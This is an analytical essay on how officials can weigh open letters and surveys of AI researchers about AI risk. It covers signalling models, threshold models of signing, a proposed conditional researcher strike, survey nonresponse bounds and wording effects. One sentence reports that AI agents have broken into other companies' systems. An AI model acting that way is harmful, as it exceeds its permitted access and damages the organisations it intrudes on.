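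Suppose a scientist has measured a danger on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely beforehand. An official wants rules exactly as strict as the danger warrants, and the scientist wants them 0.1 stricter. If the official believed exact figures, a scientist who had measured 0.5 would report 0.6. The official would expect this and so wouldn't believe them. The scientist can still credibly report whether the danger is above or below 0.3. The official sets the rules at 0.15, the middle of the lower range, on hearing "low", and at 0.65 on hearing "high". A scientist who had measured exactly 0.3 would want rules at 0.4, which is equally far from both, so a scientist with a lower or higher measurement has no reason to lie about the range. The scientist could credibly distinguish up to seven ranges if they wanted rules only 0.01 stricter, but could convey nothing if they wanted them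 0.25 or more stricter.

On this account, an alarming number in a letter won't impress an official who suspects the signatories of wanting stricter rules than the evidence supports. The official may take the number to mean only "high". Asking several advisers separately can help, because advisers with different aims won't exaggerate in the same way and the official can compare their answers. A joint letter doesn't allow that comparison, because all the signatories endorse the same text.

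An expert can state a belief more convincingly by doing something costly, because someone who didn't hold the belief would be unlikely to do it. Such an act is called a costly signal. The economist Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, developed the idea for employers who can't observe how productive an applicant will be. In his example, less productive workers are worth 1 to the employer and more productive workers are worth 2. A unit of education costs the first group 1 and the second group 0.5. If the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else, a less productive worker would have to spend 1.5 to earn an extra 1, and so doesn't study. A more productive worker spends only 0.75 to earn the same extra 1, and so does. The employer can then tell them apart, even if education has taught them nothing useful.

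A signal is informative only if the two groups have different incentives to send it. If a unit of education cost everyone 0.5, all the workers would get it and the employer would learn nothing. Signing an open letter can annoy managers or put off a future employer. A worried employee may accept that risk for the chance of making AI safer, while an unworried one would gain nothing by taking it. But if signing brings publicity or pleases the boss, unworried people have a reason to sign too. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed *Pacing the Frontier*, so their employees probably risked less by signing than they would have at a company that opposed it, which makes their signatures weaker evidence of worry.

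How much weaker depends on how often each kind of employee would sign. Suppose that 40 per cent of worried employees and 10 per cent of unworried ones would sign a letter, and that an official had guessed that 20 per cent of the staff were worried. In a company of 1,000 people, 80 of the 200 worried employees would sign, and so would 80 of the 800 unworried ones. The official should therefore raise the probability that a given signer is worried from 20 to 50 per cent. The signature quadruples the odds, from one to four to one to one.

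If signing were so easy that 60 per cent of worried and 50 per cent of unworried employees did it, a signature would raise the probability that an employee is worried only from 20 to 23 per cent. At the original rates, not signing lowers that probability from 20 to about 14 per cent.

These odds are about the employee's state of mind, but an official mainly wants to know whether AI is dangerous. Two signatures do not multiply the odds of danger by sixteen, because both employees may have been frightened by the same flawed experiment. Costly signatures can show that people are sincere, but the ceiling of 1/ρ still applies when sincere people make correlated errors.

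An adviser's known leaning also affects how much an official can learn from the advice. In 1985 the political scientist Randall Calvert published a model of how a rational decision-maker uses imperfect advice. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, uses this model to argue that a leader can learn of harm from a biased adviser's unexpected recommendation in a way they can't from neutral advice.

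An adviser from the AI industry might recommend restrictions in 30 per cent of the cases that call for them and in 2 per cent of those that don't. When this adviser recommends restrictions, the odds that they are necessary rise fifteenfold. A campaigner who recommends them in 98 per cent of the cases that call for them and 70 per cent of the others raises the odds by a factor of only 1.4. The campaigner's advice is very informative on the rare occasions when they say that no restriction is necessary. By this reasoning, Yann LeCun's signature on a call to halt AI development would tell an official more than another from Yoshua Bengio.

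The heads of AI companies seem to fit Calvert's case, because they earn money from the technology they warned about in the extinction statement. But the official has to know which way they are biased. If signing served their commercial interests, as some critics suspect, their warning is not surprising.

Calvert also found that under some reasonable conditions a rational decision-maker should favour sources that share their leaning, even if biased advice is no easier to get, because a like-minded adviser is worth listening to when they disagree. A minister who dislikes regulation might therefore ignore a letter from known campaigners without being closed-minded, and change course when a friend in the industry raises the same concern.

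Governments often have to choose between AI company staff, who know most about unreleased models, and advisers who know less but share the government's aims. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) models this kind of choice. A leader may at first consult both advisers. If the better-informed adviser becomes more biased, the leader may drop the aligned one, because this keeps the informed adviser truthful. If the bias grows further, the leader replaces the informed adviser. Company employees could therefore lose influence by joining too many campaigns, even if they knew more than any other adviser.

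### Waiting for others to sign

A public statement can help its signers act together even if no official reads it. Suppose three engineers would each refuse to work on a risky project only if the other two also refused. A colleague tells each of them privately that the other two are worried. Each now knows the others share the concern, but not whether they have been told the same thing, so each may still expect to refuse alone. If all three see their names on one public list, each also knows that the others know. The political scientist Michael Chwe has used this idea, called common knowledge, to explain why public ceremonies and widely watched advertisements can coordinate people when private messages can't.

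John Schulman signed *Pacing the Frontier* partly to create common knowledge. He also wanted AI companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the US government got involved. A list of names can help people discover that they would all accept the same way of coordinating, though it can't set up that coordination by itself.

Some people hide their opinions, which makes it harder for anyone to discover how many others agree with them. The economist Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for misstating what one wants because of social pressure. If everyone at a company privately favours slowing down but publicly praises speed, each employee may believe they are the only doubter. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, list hidden preferences among the explanations for the revolution in Iran and the collapse of the Soviet Union, both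 of which surprised observers.

The sociologist Granovetter (1978) showed in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* that even people who act openly on their preferences can produce surprising results. A person's threshold is the number of others who must act before that person joins in. Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square where a riot might begin, with one person at each threshold from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

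If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody is willing to be the second rioter, and the riot ends there. The average threshold rises only from 49.50 to 49.51. A reporter would probably describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker, although 99 of the 100 people are the same. Granovetter concluded that it is "hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes".

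Macy and Evtushenko give the general rule that, for everyone in a group to join, more than *L* people must have a threshold of *L* or less, for every *L* from zero to one less than the size of the group. A hundred researchers who would each sign if just one other person already had would all stay silent because none would go first, even though they are far keener on average than Granovetter's first crowd. A letter may therefore attract few signatures even in a field full of potential supporters, and some of the people who sign a popular letter may have joined only because everyone else had.

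Some people will sign a letter only if enough others already have, and organisers can meet that condition by recruiting signatories privately before publication. If the Future of Life Institute had published the pause letter with a single name, a researcher who wanted 200 other signatories would have had to wait for 199 more people to sign. The institute released it with hundreds of names, which met that researcher's condition on the first day.

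Real people are also less rigid than the ones in Granovetter's square. In computer simulations, Macy and Evtushenko let people sometimes join early or drop out by chance. At one setting, someone who needed two companions but had only one still had about a 45 per cent chance of joining in each round, so the small gap that stopped the second riot matters much less. A little individual randomness made the group's behaviour more predictable, and in large groups it sometimes started movements that had no willing leader. These people were simulated, but the results suggest that a single missing threshold is unlikely to stop thousands of researchers. A large group of people who each want a thousand companions before signing is a more serious obstacle.

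Anonymous signing lowers the risk to each employee and so should lower their thresholds for signing. Each anonymous signature also raises the total that hesitant colleagues see. But anonymity won't help someone who is waiting for their own manager or closest teammate to sign, because they can't tell whether that person has. Granovetter noted a similar problem in crowds, where people may react to those they know rather than to the group as a whole. Anonymity also makes a signature a weaker costly signal, because people who aren't worried risk less by signing too. Organisers who want to start a wave of signatures may accept a weaker signal, while those who want to convince a sceptical minister have more reason to insist on names.

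### A pledge to stop if others stop

In May 2026, *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* applied this reasoning to a work stoppage. The proposal, inspired partly by biologists' voluntary halt to work on mirror life, was that researchers promise to stop advancing AI models for at least *K* months if at least *N* employees of each frontier company made the same promise. It left both numbers for researchers to settle and provisionally listed the companies as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Participants could take a holiday, walk out against company policy, or come to work and do only safety research.

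The author wanted to begin with a survey of whether employees would accept any version of the pledge. If so, a secure website would collect real names and check where each person worked. It would keep the names confidential unless the trigger was reached, but publish a running total for each company, with the companies' names disguised. Participants could then see how close the stoppage was and plan for it.

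A conditional promise can succeed where a gradual build-up fails. In Granovetter's second crowd, only one person riots. Suppose everyone in it is asked to sign a pledge that takes effect only if 50 people sign. Exactly 50 people have thresholds of 49 or lower, and they can all sign, knowing that either 49 others will act with them or the pledge won't take effect. Once they act, the person with threshold 50 joins, followed by everyone else.

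The proposed trigger is harder to reach than this, because every company has to supply *N* people. If *N* were 100, and six companies had 500 pledges each while the seventh had 99, nothing would happen. The rule protects researchers from stopping while a rival's staff carry on, but it lets the least enthusiastic workforce block all the others. Chinese researchers might face government scrutiny as well as losing their jobs, and the author asked whether a version without them would still be worthwhile.

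The author expected benefits at every stage. The survey would identify what holds researchers back. The running totals would show governments how many people were willing to make a personal sacrifice, which the author considered stronger evidence than an ordinary open letter. A stoppage would give safety researchers and governments more time. If few people pledged, the author thought this would undermine the argument that the industry can regulate itself.

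The claim about personal cost is only partly right, because a signer loses little before the trigger is reached unless the pledge leaks. Suppose walking out would cost a researcher $200,000. If they think there is a 1 per cent chance of reaching the trigger, their expected cost is $2,000, and at 50 per cent it is $100,000. A high *N* makes the trigger less likely to be reached, so the promise is safer to sign but also less informative. The totals would become more convincing as they approached the trigger, because people who didn't mean it would then have good reason to withdraw.

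The argument from failure has a similar weakness. If a large number of pledges would strengthen the case for government action, a small number must weaken it at least a little. An official might reasonably conclude from a low total that few researchers were worried. But many might have been worried but afraid to sign, or might not have heard of the pledge. The preliminary survey could help distinguish these explanations.

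The practical obstacles are substantial. Verifying a work email address risked alerting the employer. A survey about sensitive beliefs would probably need approval from a research ethics board, which would require a university or similar partner. Researchers could lose their jobs, and those on the common H-1B work visa would then have 60 days to find a new sponsor before losing the right to stay in the United States. Some may not have the savings to go unpaid, and others may think their own work is harmless.

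A commenter on the proposal argued that progress might depend more on computing power and data than on researchers. The author replied that companies still needed their staff, but agreed that time might be running out for a walkout to have a major effect. As AI systems take over more of the research, a strike by human researchers would slow it less.

### From shared facts to a policy

Even if signatures proved that researchers were sincere, well informed and independent, an official could accept everything they believed about AI and still reject what they asked for. The jury theorem applies only to questions with a correct answer, such as what the average temperature will be in 2100. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that whether a parliament should spend more on health depends partly on what people ought to value, and some philosophers doubt that there are facts about that.

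Suppose every AI researcher agreed that a one-year delay would cut the chance of an accident killing 50 million people from 5 to 4 per cent, but would also postpone medicines that would have saved a million lives. On average, the delay would prevent 500,000 deaths and lead to a million others. An official who counts expected deaths would reject it. Another might accept it, because they think a single catastrophe on that scale is far worse than the same number of deaths spread over many hospitals. Knowledge of neural networks doesn't settle which official is right, so another thousand signatures wouldn't help.

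The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. addressed this step in *The Honest Broker* (2007). In his terms, an issue advocate tries to narrow the choice to a preferred policy, while an honest broker sets out a range of policies and their likely consequences and leaves the choice to others. The signatories of the pause letter were advocates, since they asked for a particular halt. An honest broker would have compared that halt with licensing, audits, legal liability and doing nothing. Pielke considers open advocacy a normal part of democracy, but he objects to scientists who present a political preference as though the evidence required it.

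Pielke also recognised that evidence sometimes comes close to settling a decision. People in a building all want to survive, so learning that a tornado is approaching is enough to send them to the basement. In a dispute over abortion, more scientific information won't produce agreement, because people's values differ. The extinction statement looks like a tornado warning, as almost everybody wants humanity to survive. But researchers disagree about how likely extinction is, and the ways of avoiding it would burden some people much more than others.

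One objection to expert letters is that expertise gives scientists no special authority over values, so a Turing Award winner's opinion on whether a risk is worth taking should count for no more than anyone else's. The objection has force against statements that move straight from "AI could be dangerous" to "governments must stop it", but less against advice about how to achieve a chosen goal. Once a government has decided that no AI system should be able to copy itself without permission, researchers can say whether a limit on training computation would achieve this, or whether developers would have to test each model. This advice takes the government's goal as given and can be right or wrong about how to achieve it.

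Such advice still has to come from people who know about the means in question. AI researchers can judge whether a test would detect a model that copies itself. But it takes specialists in diplomacy and economics to judge whether China would comply with a treaty, or whether a pause would drive talented staff to less careful companies, and a machine learning researcher's signature adds little on either question.

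The two conditions in the Future of Life Institute's superintelligence statement roughly divide the work between scientists, who would answer the technical question, and citizens, who would say whether they want the technology. The division isn't complete, since somebody has to decide how small a risk counts as safe. An engineer may be able to show that a system has a one in a million chance of escaping control each year, but the people who would live with that risk have as good a claim as the engineer to say whether it is low enough.

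## What surveys of AI researchers show, and what a majority in them means

Unlike a list of names such as *Pacing the Frontier*, an expert survey has a denominator, the number of people asked. But most AI researchers who receive a survey don't answer it, which limits what anyone can conclude about their views.

### The people who do not answer

Suppose a survey goes to everyone in a group. Let *r* be the response rate and *s* the share of respondents who agree with a statement. Respondents who agree then make up *r*·*s* of the group. The people who didn't answer make up 1 − *r*, and they might all disagree or all agree. So the share of the whole group that agrees lies between *r*·*s* and *r*·*s* + (1 − *r*).

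Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people an invitation to the survey reported in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* Most had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The rest included about 100 doctoral students, some 20 LinkedIn contacts and members of an AI safety fellowship in Cambridge. About 10 per cent answered, or 111 people, and 78 per cent of them agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks" (the paper's results table has 77 per cent). The share of all those invited who agree could therefore be anywhere from 7.8 per cent (0.10 × 0.78), if none of the people who didn't answer agree, to 97.8 per cent, if all of them do.

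Neither extreme is believable, because the 979 nonrespondents are unlikely to all hold the same view. A more useful question is how much they would have to differ from respondents for the majority to disappear. If *t* is the share of nonrespondents who agree, the share of the whole group who agree is *r*·*s* + (1 − *r*)·*t*. For Field's survey, this falls below half when *t* is below 47 per cent, so nonrespondents would have to be at least 31 points less likely to agree than respondents. That is a big difference but not an absurd one, because the survey and its reading passage took up to 15 minutes, and a researcher who thinks catastrophic risk is science fiction has little reason to complete them.

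Field acknowledges that people interested in AI safety may have been more likely to answer. The safety fellowship can't explain the result, because only ten respondents were safety researchers, and even if all ten agreed with the statement, so did about 75 per cent of the others. The harder problem is that ordinary academics may have opened the email because they were already worried.

The same formula can describe an open letter if each signature counts as a yes. Then *s* is 1, and the bounds run from *r* to 100 per cent. A letter can establish a minimum level of support, but it cannot lower the maximum as each no in a survey does.

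A survey can establish that a majority of the people invited agree, without assuming anything about nonrespondents, only if the response rate multiplied by the share of respondents who agree is more than one half. If 78 per cent of respondents agree, at least 65 per cent of the people invited must answer. Even if all respondents agree, more than half of the people invited must answer.

### How likely researchers think a catastrophe is

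AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran what was then the largest survey of AI researchers in October 2023. It wrote to people who had recently published at six leading AI venues and paid them to take part. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports that 2,778 people answered, 15 per cent of those contacted. To keep the survey short, the team gave most questions only to a random subset of respondents.

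The journal article came out two years after the survey, so the answers show what respondents thought then, and opinion was already changing fast. The survey asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which the team called high-level machine intelligence. Respondents put the chance of this at 50 per cent by 2047, thirteen years earlier than in the team's previous survey, in 2022.

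The team asked respondents to assume that such machines would exist, and to divide 100 per cent probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The median answer for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 5 per cent and the mean 9 per cent. Sixty-eight per cent thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of them gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 per cent chance.

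Each respondent also answered one of three direct questions about the chance of extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Depending on the question, between 41 and 51 per cent put the chance at 10 per cent or more. The figure was 47 per cent for the question about future AI advances causing such an outcome, and 51 per cent for the one about people's inability to control advanced AI causing it. The second figure ought to be lower, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, but it suggests that these probabilities are rough estimates.

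Grace and colleagues tried to reduce nonresponse bias and checked for what remained. They revealed little about the survey's content before people agreed to take it, so that worry about AI would have less influence on who joined. Most groups responded at similar rates, and more than 90 per cent of those who saw any given question answered it. The researchers found no bias large enough to affect the results much.

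The survey also asked how much respondents had thought about these subjects. Those who had thought more about AI risk gave higher chances of extremely bad outcomes, so a sample made up mostly of them would be misleading. But only 10.3 per cent had thought extensively about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Even if all of them were among the 38 per cent of respondents who gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10 per cent chance, about 31 per cent of the remaining respondents must have done so too.

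These tests make a severe bias less likely but can't rule it out. Two researchers with the same seniority, country and field may hold opposite opinions about extinction, and comparing response rates by group can't reveal that only the worried one answered.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main professional association for AI researchers, was invited to take the survey but declined after reading the questions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports his complaint that many of them took the viewpoint of people who already fear extinction. He particularly objected to being told to assume that machines will one day outperform people at everything, an assumption not every researcher accepts.

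The assumption does matter for the question about five outcomes. Someone who thinks such machines will never exist might give them a 20 per cent chance of ending in disaster and still expect no disaster. But the first direct question on extinction does not include this assumption, and its median answer was also 5 per cent. Sceptics could also express their views in a question about how far people's concerns about future AI risks came from misunderstanding AI research, to which 55 per cent answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely".

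Dietterich's refusal is perhaps better evidence than his argument. A sceptic who dislikes the questions and doesn't answer them raises the average answer. Nonresponse bias would arise this way, though one refusal doesn't establish a pattern, and some worried researchers must have ignored the email too.

Surveys with other questions and populations have given different results. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which Michael and colleagues asked computational linguists whether AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Of the 327 people who answered, out of a target population of 6,323, 36 per cent agreed. The bounds for all these surveys are very wide.

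| Survey and statement | Response rate | Share of respondents who agree | Possible share of the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field: technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 10% | 78% | 8–98% |
| Grace and colleagues: society should give AI safety research more priority | 15% | 70% | 11–96% |
| Grace and colleagues: slower AI progress would be best for humanity's future | 15% | 35% | 5–90% |
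| Michael and colleagues: AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe like nuclear war | 5% | 36% | 2–97% |

### What worries them most

University College London surveyed still more researchers in the summer of 2024. Of the 4,260 respondents, 71 per cent had doctorates (Tech Brew, 2025). Fifty-four per cent said AI had more benefits than risks, 33 per cent said the two were about equal, and 9 per cent said the risks were greater. When asked in an open question what worried them most, only about 3 per cent named existential risk.

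The 3 per cent is compatible with the finding that roughly half of AI Impacts' respondents gave extinction a 10 per cent chance or more, though people can quote the first to dismiss the extinction statement and the second to defend it. A researcher who gives human extinction a 5 per cent chance, and thinks it almost certain that AI will flood elections with fake videos, may well write "disinformation" when asked for a single worry.

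AI Impacts' own survey had a similar result. Respondents rated how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information, for example through deepfakes, came first, with 86 per cent calling it a substantial or extreme concern. A powerful AI system causing a catastrophe because its goals are wrong came seventh by the share who chose "extreme concern". Some of these respondents had also given extinction a substantial probability.

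Asking an open question avoids suggesting extinction to respondents, but they write down whatever comes to mind first and may have other worries they don't name. The 3 per cent is a fair estimate of how many respondents were thinking foremost of existential risk, but not of how many thought the risk was real.

### Who receives the questions

The choice of whom to ask can change the answer more than any of this. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a version of AI Impacts' extinction question to attendees of a Harvard event on the subject. Before the event, their mean estimate was 50.5 per cent, compared with 16.2 per cent among the AI researchers. Some of the gap could come from small changes to the question, the use of ranges instead of exact numbers, or two more years of AI progress. But people who choose to attend such an event are probably more worried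 than most to begin with.

The same caution applies to a 2026 survey of leaders and thinkers in AI safety, taken at a summit on existential risk. The organisers published answers from 59 people who had agreed to share them. Those who expected powerful AI sooner tended to give higher estimates of existential risk, but the correlation was only −0.25, so differences in expected dates account for about 6 per cent of the variation in risk estimates. The two beliefs therefore did not always go together among these respondents. The survey is weak evidence about AI researchers in general, because few people attend such a summit unless they already take the risk seriously.

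Different kinds of experts also disagree. In 2022 Karger and colleagues asked several groups for the chance that AI would drive humanity to extinction by 2100. The median was 3 per cent among AI experts, 4.75 per cent among general experts on existential risk, and 0.38 per cent among superforecasters. Superforecasters know less about AI than the AI experts do, but they have unusually good records of predicting world events over shorter periods.

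Academics may be more reluctant than company staff to talk about the future at all. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), which describes an October 2026 event organised by the AI safety non-profit FAR.AI, traces this reluctance to the "AI winters", the periods when AI researchers had a reputation for promising too much. The field became more cautious afterwards and valued rigorous results over predictions. Two-thirds of Field's respondents were academics, and conference authors include many people who have never worked on the largest models. A majority of frontier company employees could therefore support *Pacing the Frontier* even if a majority of conference authors did not.

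In Field's data, however, the 18 industry respondents were slightly more inclined than academics to think that people overstate catastrophic risks, so there is no simple split between worried industry researchers and unworried academics. Eighteen respondents are too few to settle much, and "industry" covers engineers at banks as well as at OpenAI.

With two colleagues, Field also interviewed 25 leading researchers from frontier AI companies and universities about AI systems that automate AI research. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The academics were more sceptical than the company researchers about explosive growth in capabilities. The interviewers chose participants partly for their range of views. This is a good way to collect arguments, but it means that the ratio of sceptics to believers reflects the interviewers'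 choices, so the result does not show that 80 per cent of AI researchers agree.

Respondents' knowledge varies too. Field asked about instrumental convergence, the idea that advanced AI systems will tend to pursue certain subgoals, such as self-preservation, whatever their final goals are. Sixty-three per cent had never heard of it or knew only the name. People more familiar with it were a little less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated (correlation −0.23).

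Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the safety literature. The reverse is also plausible, because people who dismiss a subject don't usually learn its vocabulary. The most concerned respondents knew slightly less about some engineering concepts. If an official counts only people who know the safety literature as experts, that selection will make the majority look more worried.

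Nationality may also matter. AI Impacts found that respondents with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected high-level machine intelligence significantly sooner than those with degrees from North America. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) proposes surveying experts in the United States and China about the risks and how best to address them. The paper predicts "many contradictory responses and no clear majority" for now, but expects opinions to converge as the risks become more apparent. It would be important to report each country's results separately, because a large American majority could otherwise hide an opposing Chinese one.

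### How wording changes the answer

AI Impacts tested the effect of wording by randomly assigning respondents different versions of a question. Some estimated the number of years until high-level machine intelligence had a 50 per cent chance of being feasible, and others estimated the probability that it would be feasible by fixed dates. The first group's answers put the 50 per cent point 17 years away, and the second group's put it 34 years away. Because respondents were assigned at random, the wording almost certainly caused the difference.

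Grace and colleagues also asked some respondents when machines could do all human occupations, and others when machines could do all human tasks. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close. Respondents put the chance at 50 per cent by 2116 for occupations and by 2047 for tasks. Grace and colleagues do not know why the gap is so large. Part of the reason may be that respondents asked about occupations first had to think about surgeons, shop assistants and truck drivers.

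Answers to questions about very unlikely events depend the most on wording. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel”* mentions a survey on existential risk in which a change of wording altered the estimated probability by a factor of 750,000. In one version respondents gave a percentage, and in the other they gave odds after seeing the odds of some rare events. The respondents were college graduates with no special expertise. Grace and colleagues think that AI researchers, who are used to numbers, may be less easily swayed. But even a factor of 750, a thousandth as large, would turn an estimate of 5 per cent into less than 0.01 per cent.

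Survey results can also be misworded when they are reported. The Forecasting Research Institute, which collects forecasts from a standing panel of AI experts, asked panellists to predict what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI most resembled a scenario of rapid progress. Their average answer was 23 per cent. The institute first reported that the experts gave rapid progress a 23 per cent chance, and it corrected the text after critics objected. An expert might be sure that progress will end up between "moderate" and "rapid", and so expect a quarter of the panel to choose "rapid". That 25 per cent is a guess about how colleagues will classify the result, not an estimate of the probability of rapid progress.

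### Slowing, stopping and carrying on

Researchers' answers about risk do not establish what they want governments to do. In October 2023, about seven months after the pause letter, AI Impacts asked which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic for humanity's future. Thirty-five per cent chose slower progress (5 per cent much slower, 30 per cent somewhat slower), 27 per cent chose the current speed, and 39 per cent chose faster progress (23 per cent somewhat faster, 16 per cent much faster).

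Respondents were to assume that any change in pace would affect all projects equally. This removed the usual worry that a cautious company or country would lose to a reckless one, but there was still no majority for slowing down. In the same survey, 70 per cent of those asked wanted society to give AI safety research more priority. Many researchers evidently saw more safety work as an alternative to slowing down, or as compatible with faster progress.

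Field's respondents divided in a similar way. They had four options for when to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the survey defined as AI that is better at science and engineering research than the best human scientists. Twenty-three per cent wanted to develop more powerful systems as fast as possible, 28 per cent wanted AGI soon but not as fast as possible, 42 per cent said "eventually, but not soon", and 7 per cent said never. A campaigner for restrictions could add up the last three options and correctly report that 77 per cent of experts reject full speed, while a lobbyist could add up the first three and report, just as correctly, that 93 per cent want AGI.

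The UCL survey asked directly whether researchers should develop AI as fast as possible. According to Tech Brew, 29 per cent of respondents agreed and about four in ten disagreed. Those who disagreed didn't necessarily want a slowdown, because someone happy with the present pace would also disagree.

Support drops further when the question is about stopping research. In a survey of 475 respondents published by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in 2025, 70 per cent opposed halting research on AGI until there is a way to control such systems fully. That condition is close to the safety condition in the superintelligence statement. But 76 per cent of respondents thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce AGI. People who don't expect current research to produce something dangerous have less reason to want it halted, and some of them might support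 a halt if they came to expect it.

Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported on 7 November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. This figure is not directly comparable with the 35 per cent that AI Impacts found in 2023. AI Impacts asked about the speed of AI progress in general, and many researchers could want slower frontier development without wanting slower progress in medical imaging or robotics. Opinion may still have shifted, because AI agents have broken into other companies' systems since the 2023 survey.

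Adding respondents who want to slow AI development to those who want to stop it also hides the choice a government would face. Suppose 55 per cent of a survey's respondents favour one or the other. If 50 per cent want a slower pace and 5 per cent want a halt, a moratorium would have very little support, and those who want a slower pace might side with the opponents of any halt. The reverse split would produce the same total. A 1945 poll of physicists in Chicago on the use of the atomic bomb had a similar problem, because it included a compromise option that readers could interpret in opposite ways. The public also distinguishes between slowing and stopping, as CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five polls whose differently worded questions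 gave majorities of between 55 and 77 per cent.

A researcher's belief in a risk does not always predict their support for a policy. In Field's survey, 43 per cent agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated, while 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. At least 20 per cent must have agreed with both. They may think that journalists exaggerate a danger that engineers should still work on. Most of the 25 interviewed researchers regarded the automation of AI research as a severe risk, and almost all favoured measures to make companies more transparent, but they disagreed over whether governments should set red lines for AI research. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* mentions researchers who say that AI will soon surpass people at every cognitive task but who seem to live as before.

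### When "most scientists" is justified

Anyone who claims that most AI scientists support a policy must first define "AI scientist." Authors at six conferences, members of a professional association and employees of frontier companies are overlapping groups, and the majority view may differ between them. The survey team then needs a list of everyone in the chosen group, so that it can contact them all or draw names at random. LinkedIn contacts and summit attendees can't substitute for that list, even if they are experts.

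A smaller survey with a high response rate would be better than another very large one. Suppose a team drew 500 names at random from a list of 20,000 authors and kept calling, writing and paying until 400 had answered. If 70 per cent of the 400 supported a policy, then between 56 and 76 per cent of the 500 would support it, whatever the other hundred thought. Sampling error could shift these figures by about four points, so even the worst case would be a narrow majority. The AI Impacts survey had nearly seven times as many respondents but a response rate of 15 per cent, so 70 per cent support among them would guarantee support from only 11 per cent of the people contacted. Collecting more answers at the same response rate would reduce sampling error but not nonresponse bias.

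If a high response rate is impossible, the team can survey a random sample of the nonrespondents with a shorter questionnaire and a larger payment. If 70 per cent of the first respondents support the policy and 65 per cent of the follow-up group do too, nonresponse is probably not a serious problem, but if only 30 per cent of the follow-up group do, the first result was badly misleading. This would test nonrespondents' opinions more directly than comparing their seniority or country with that of the first respondents.

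The question also has to describe the policy, because "Should AI development slow down?" leaves each respondent to imagine a different measure. A question about the pause letter's proposal would have specified a six-month halt for systems more powerful than GPT-4, applied to every laboratory and verifiable by outsiders. The possible answers would have included slower development, the current pace, faster development and "don't know". Testing two or three reasonable wordings would help show whether the majority depended on one of them. The team would also have to publish the wording, the full breakdown of answers and the date.

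By this standard, a campaigner can say that 70 per cent of those who answered AI Impacts' question in 2023 wanted safety research to have higher priority, or that more than half of the respondents in the survey Sandle covered favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI. The evidence does not show that most AI researchers support a moratorium. Nor does it show that most oppose one, because the 475 people who answered the association's survey might be unrepresentative in the other direction, and they answered before the events of 2026.

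Even a well-measured majority can be wrong about the facts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that the best AI system would score 14 per cent on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent on one set of these problems. AI Impacts' respondents had expected AI to write a bestselling novel twenty years before it could produce publishable mathematical theorems, yet an OpenAI model was solving open mathematical problems by 2026. In both cases, respondents underestimated the speed of progress. This doesn't show that researchers also underestimate the danger, which depends on both how capable the systems are and whether people can control them.

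The superintelligence statement would lift its prohibition once there is broad scientific consensus on safety, so a government that adopted it would need a way to measure that consensus. If the government surveyed researchers by email and 15 per cent answered, even a unanimous yes would establish agreement among only 15 per cent of researchers.

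## Experiments on how people respond to expert agreement and scientists' advocacy

Agreement among most experts can influence policy only if voters or officials respond to it. Psychologists have studied that response mostly with consensus messages, which are statements of what share of experts agree on something. The best-studied message is that 97 per cent of climate scientists think humans are changing the climate.

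### How the experiments work

van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2015), in *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief*, tested such messages on 1,104 Americans. They asked what percentage of climate scientists accept human-caused climate change, what participants believed themselves, how worried they were, and whether people should be doing more about it. Ten randomly chosen groups then saw some version of the 97 per cent figure, such as a pie chart or a metaphor. An eleventh, the control group, read unrelated news, including a story about a Star Wars cartoon. Everyone then answered the same questions again. The simplest version of this design has only two groups, with a random half of the participants seeing the message.

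People are randomly assigned to see the message or not, so a difference between the groups that is too large to be luck must come from the message. A before-and-after comparison can't show that the message caused a change, because people often change their answers the second time. At the start of the 2015 experiment, the median belief that climate change is happening was 81 on a 100-point scale. By the end it was 86 both among people who had seen the message and in the control group. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* has the same problem because it covers only people who attended the talk, with no comparable group to show whether their opinions would have changed without the talk.

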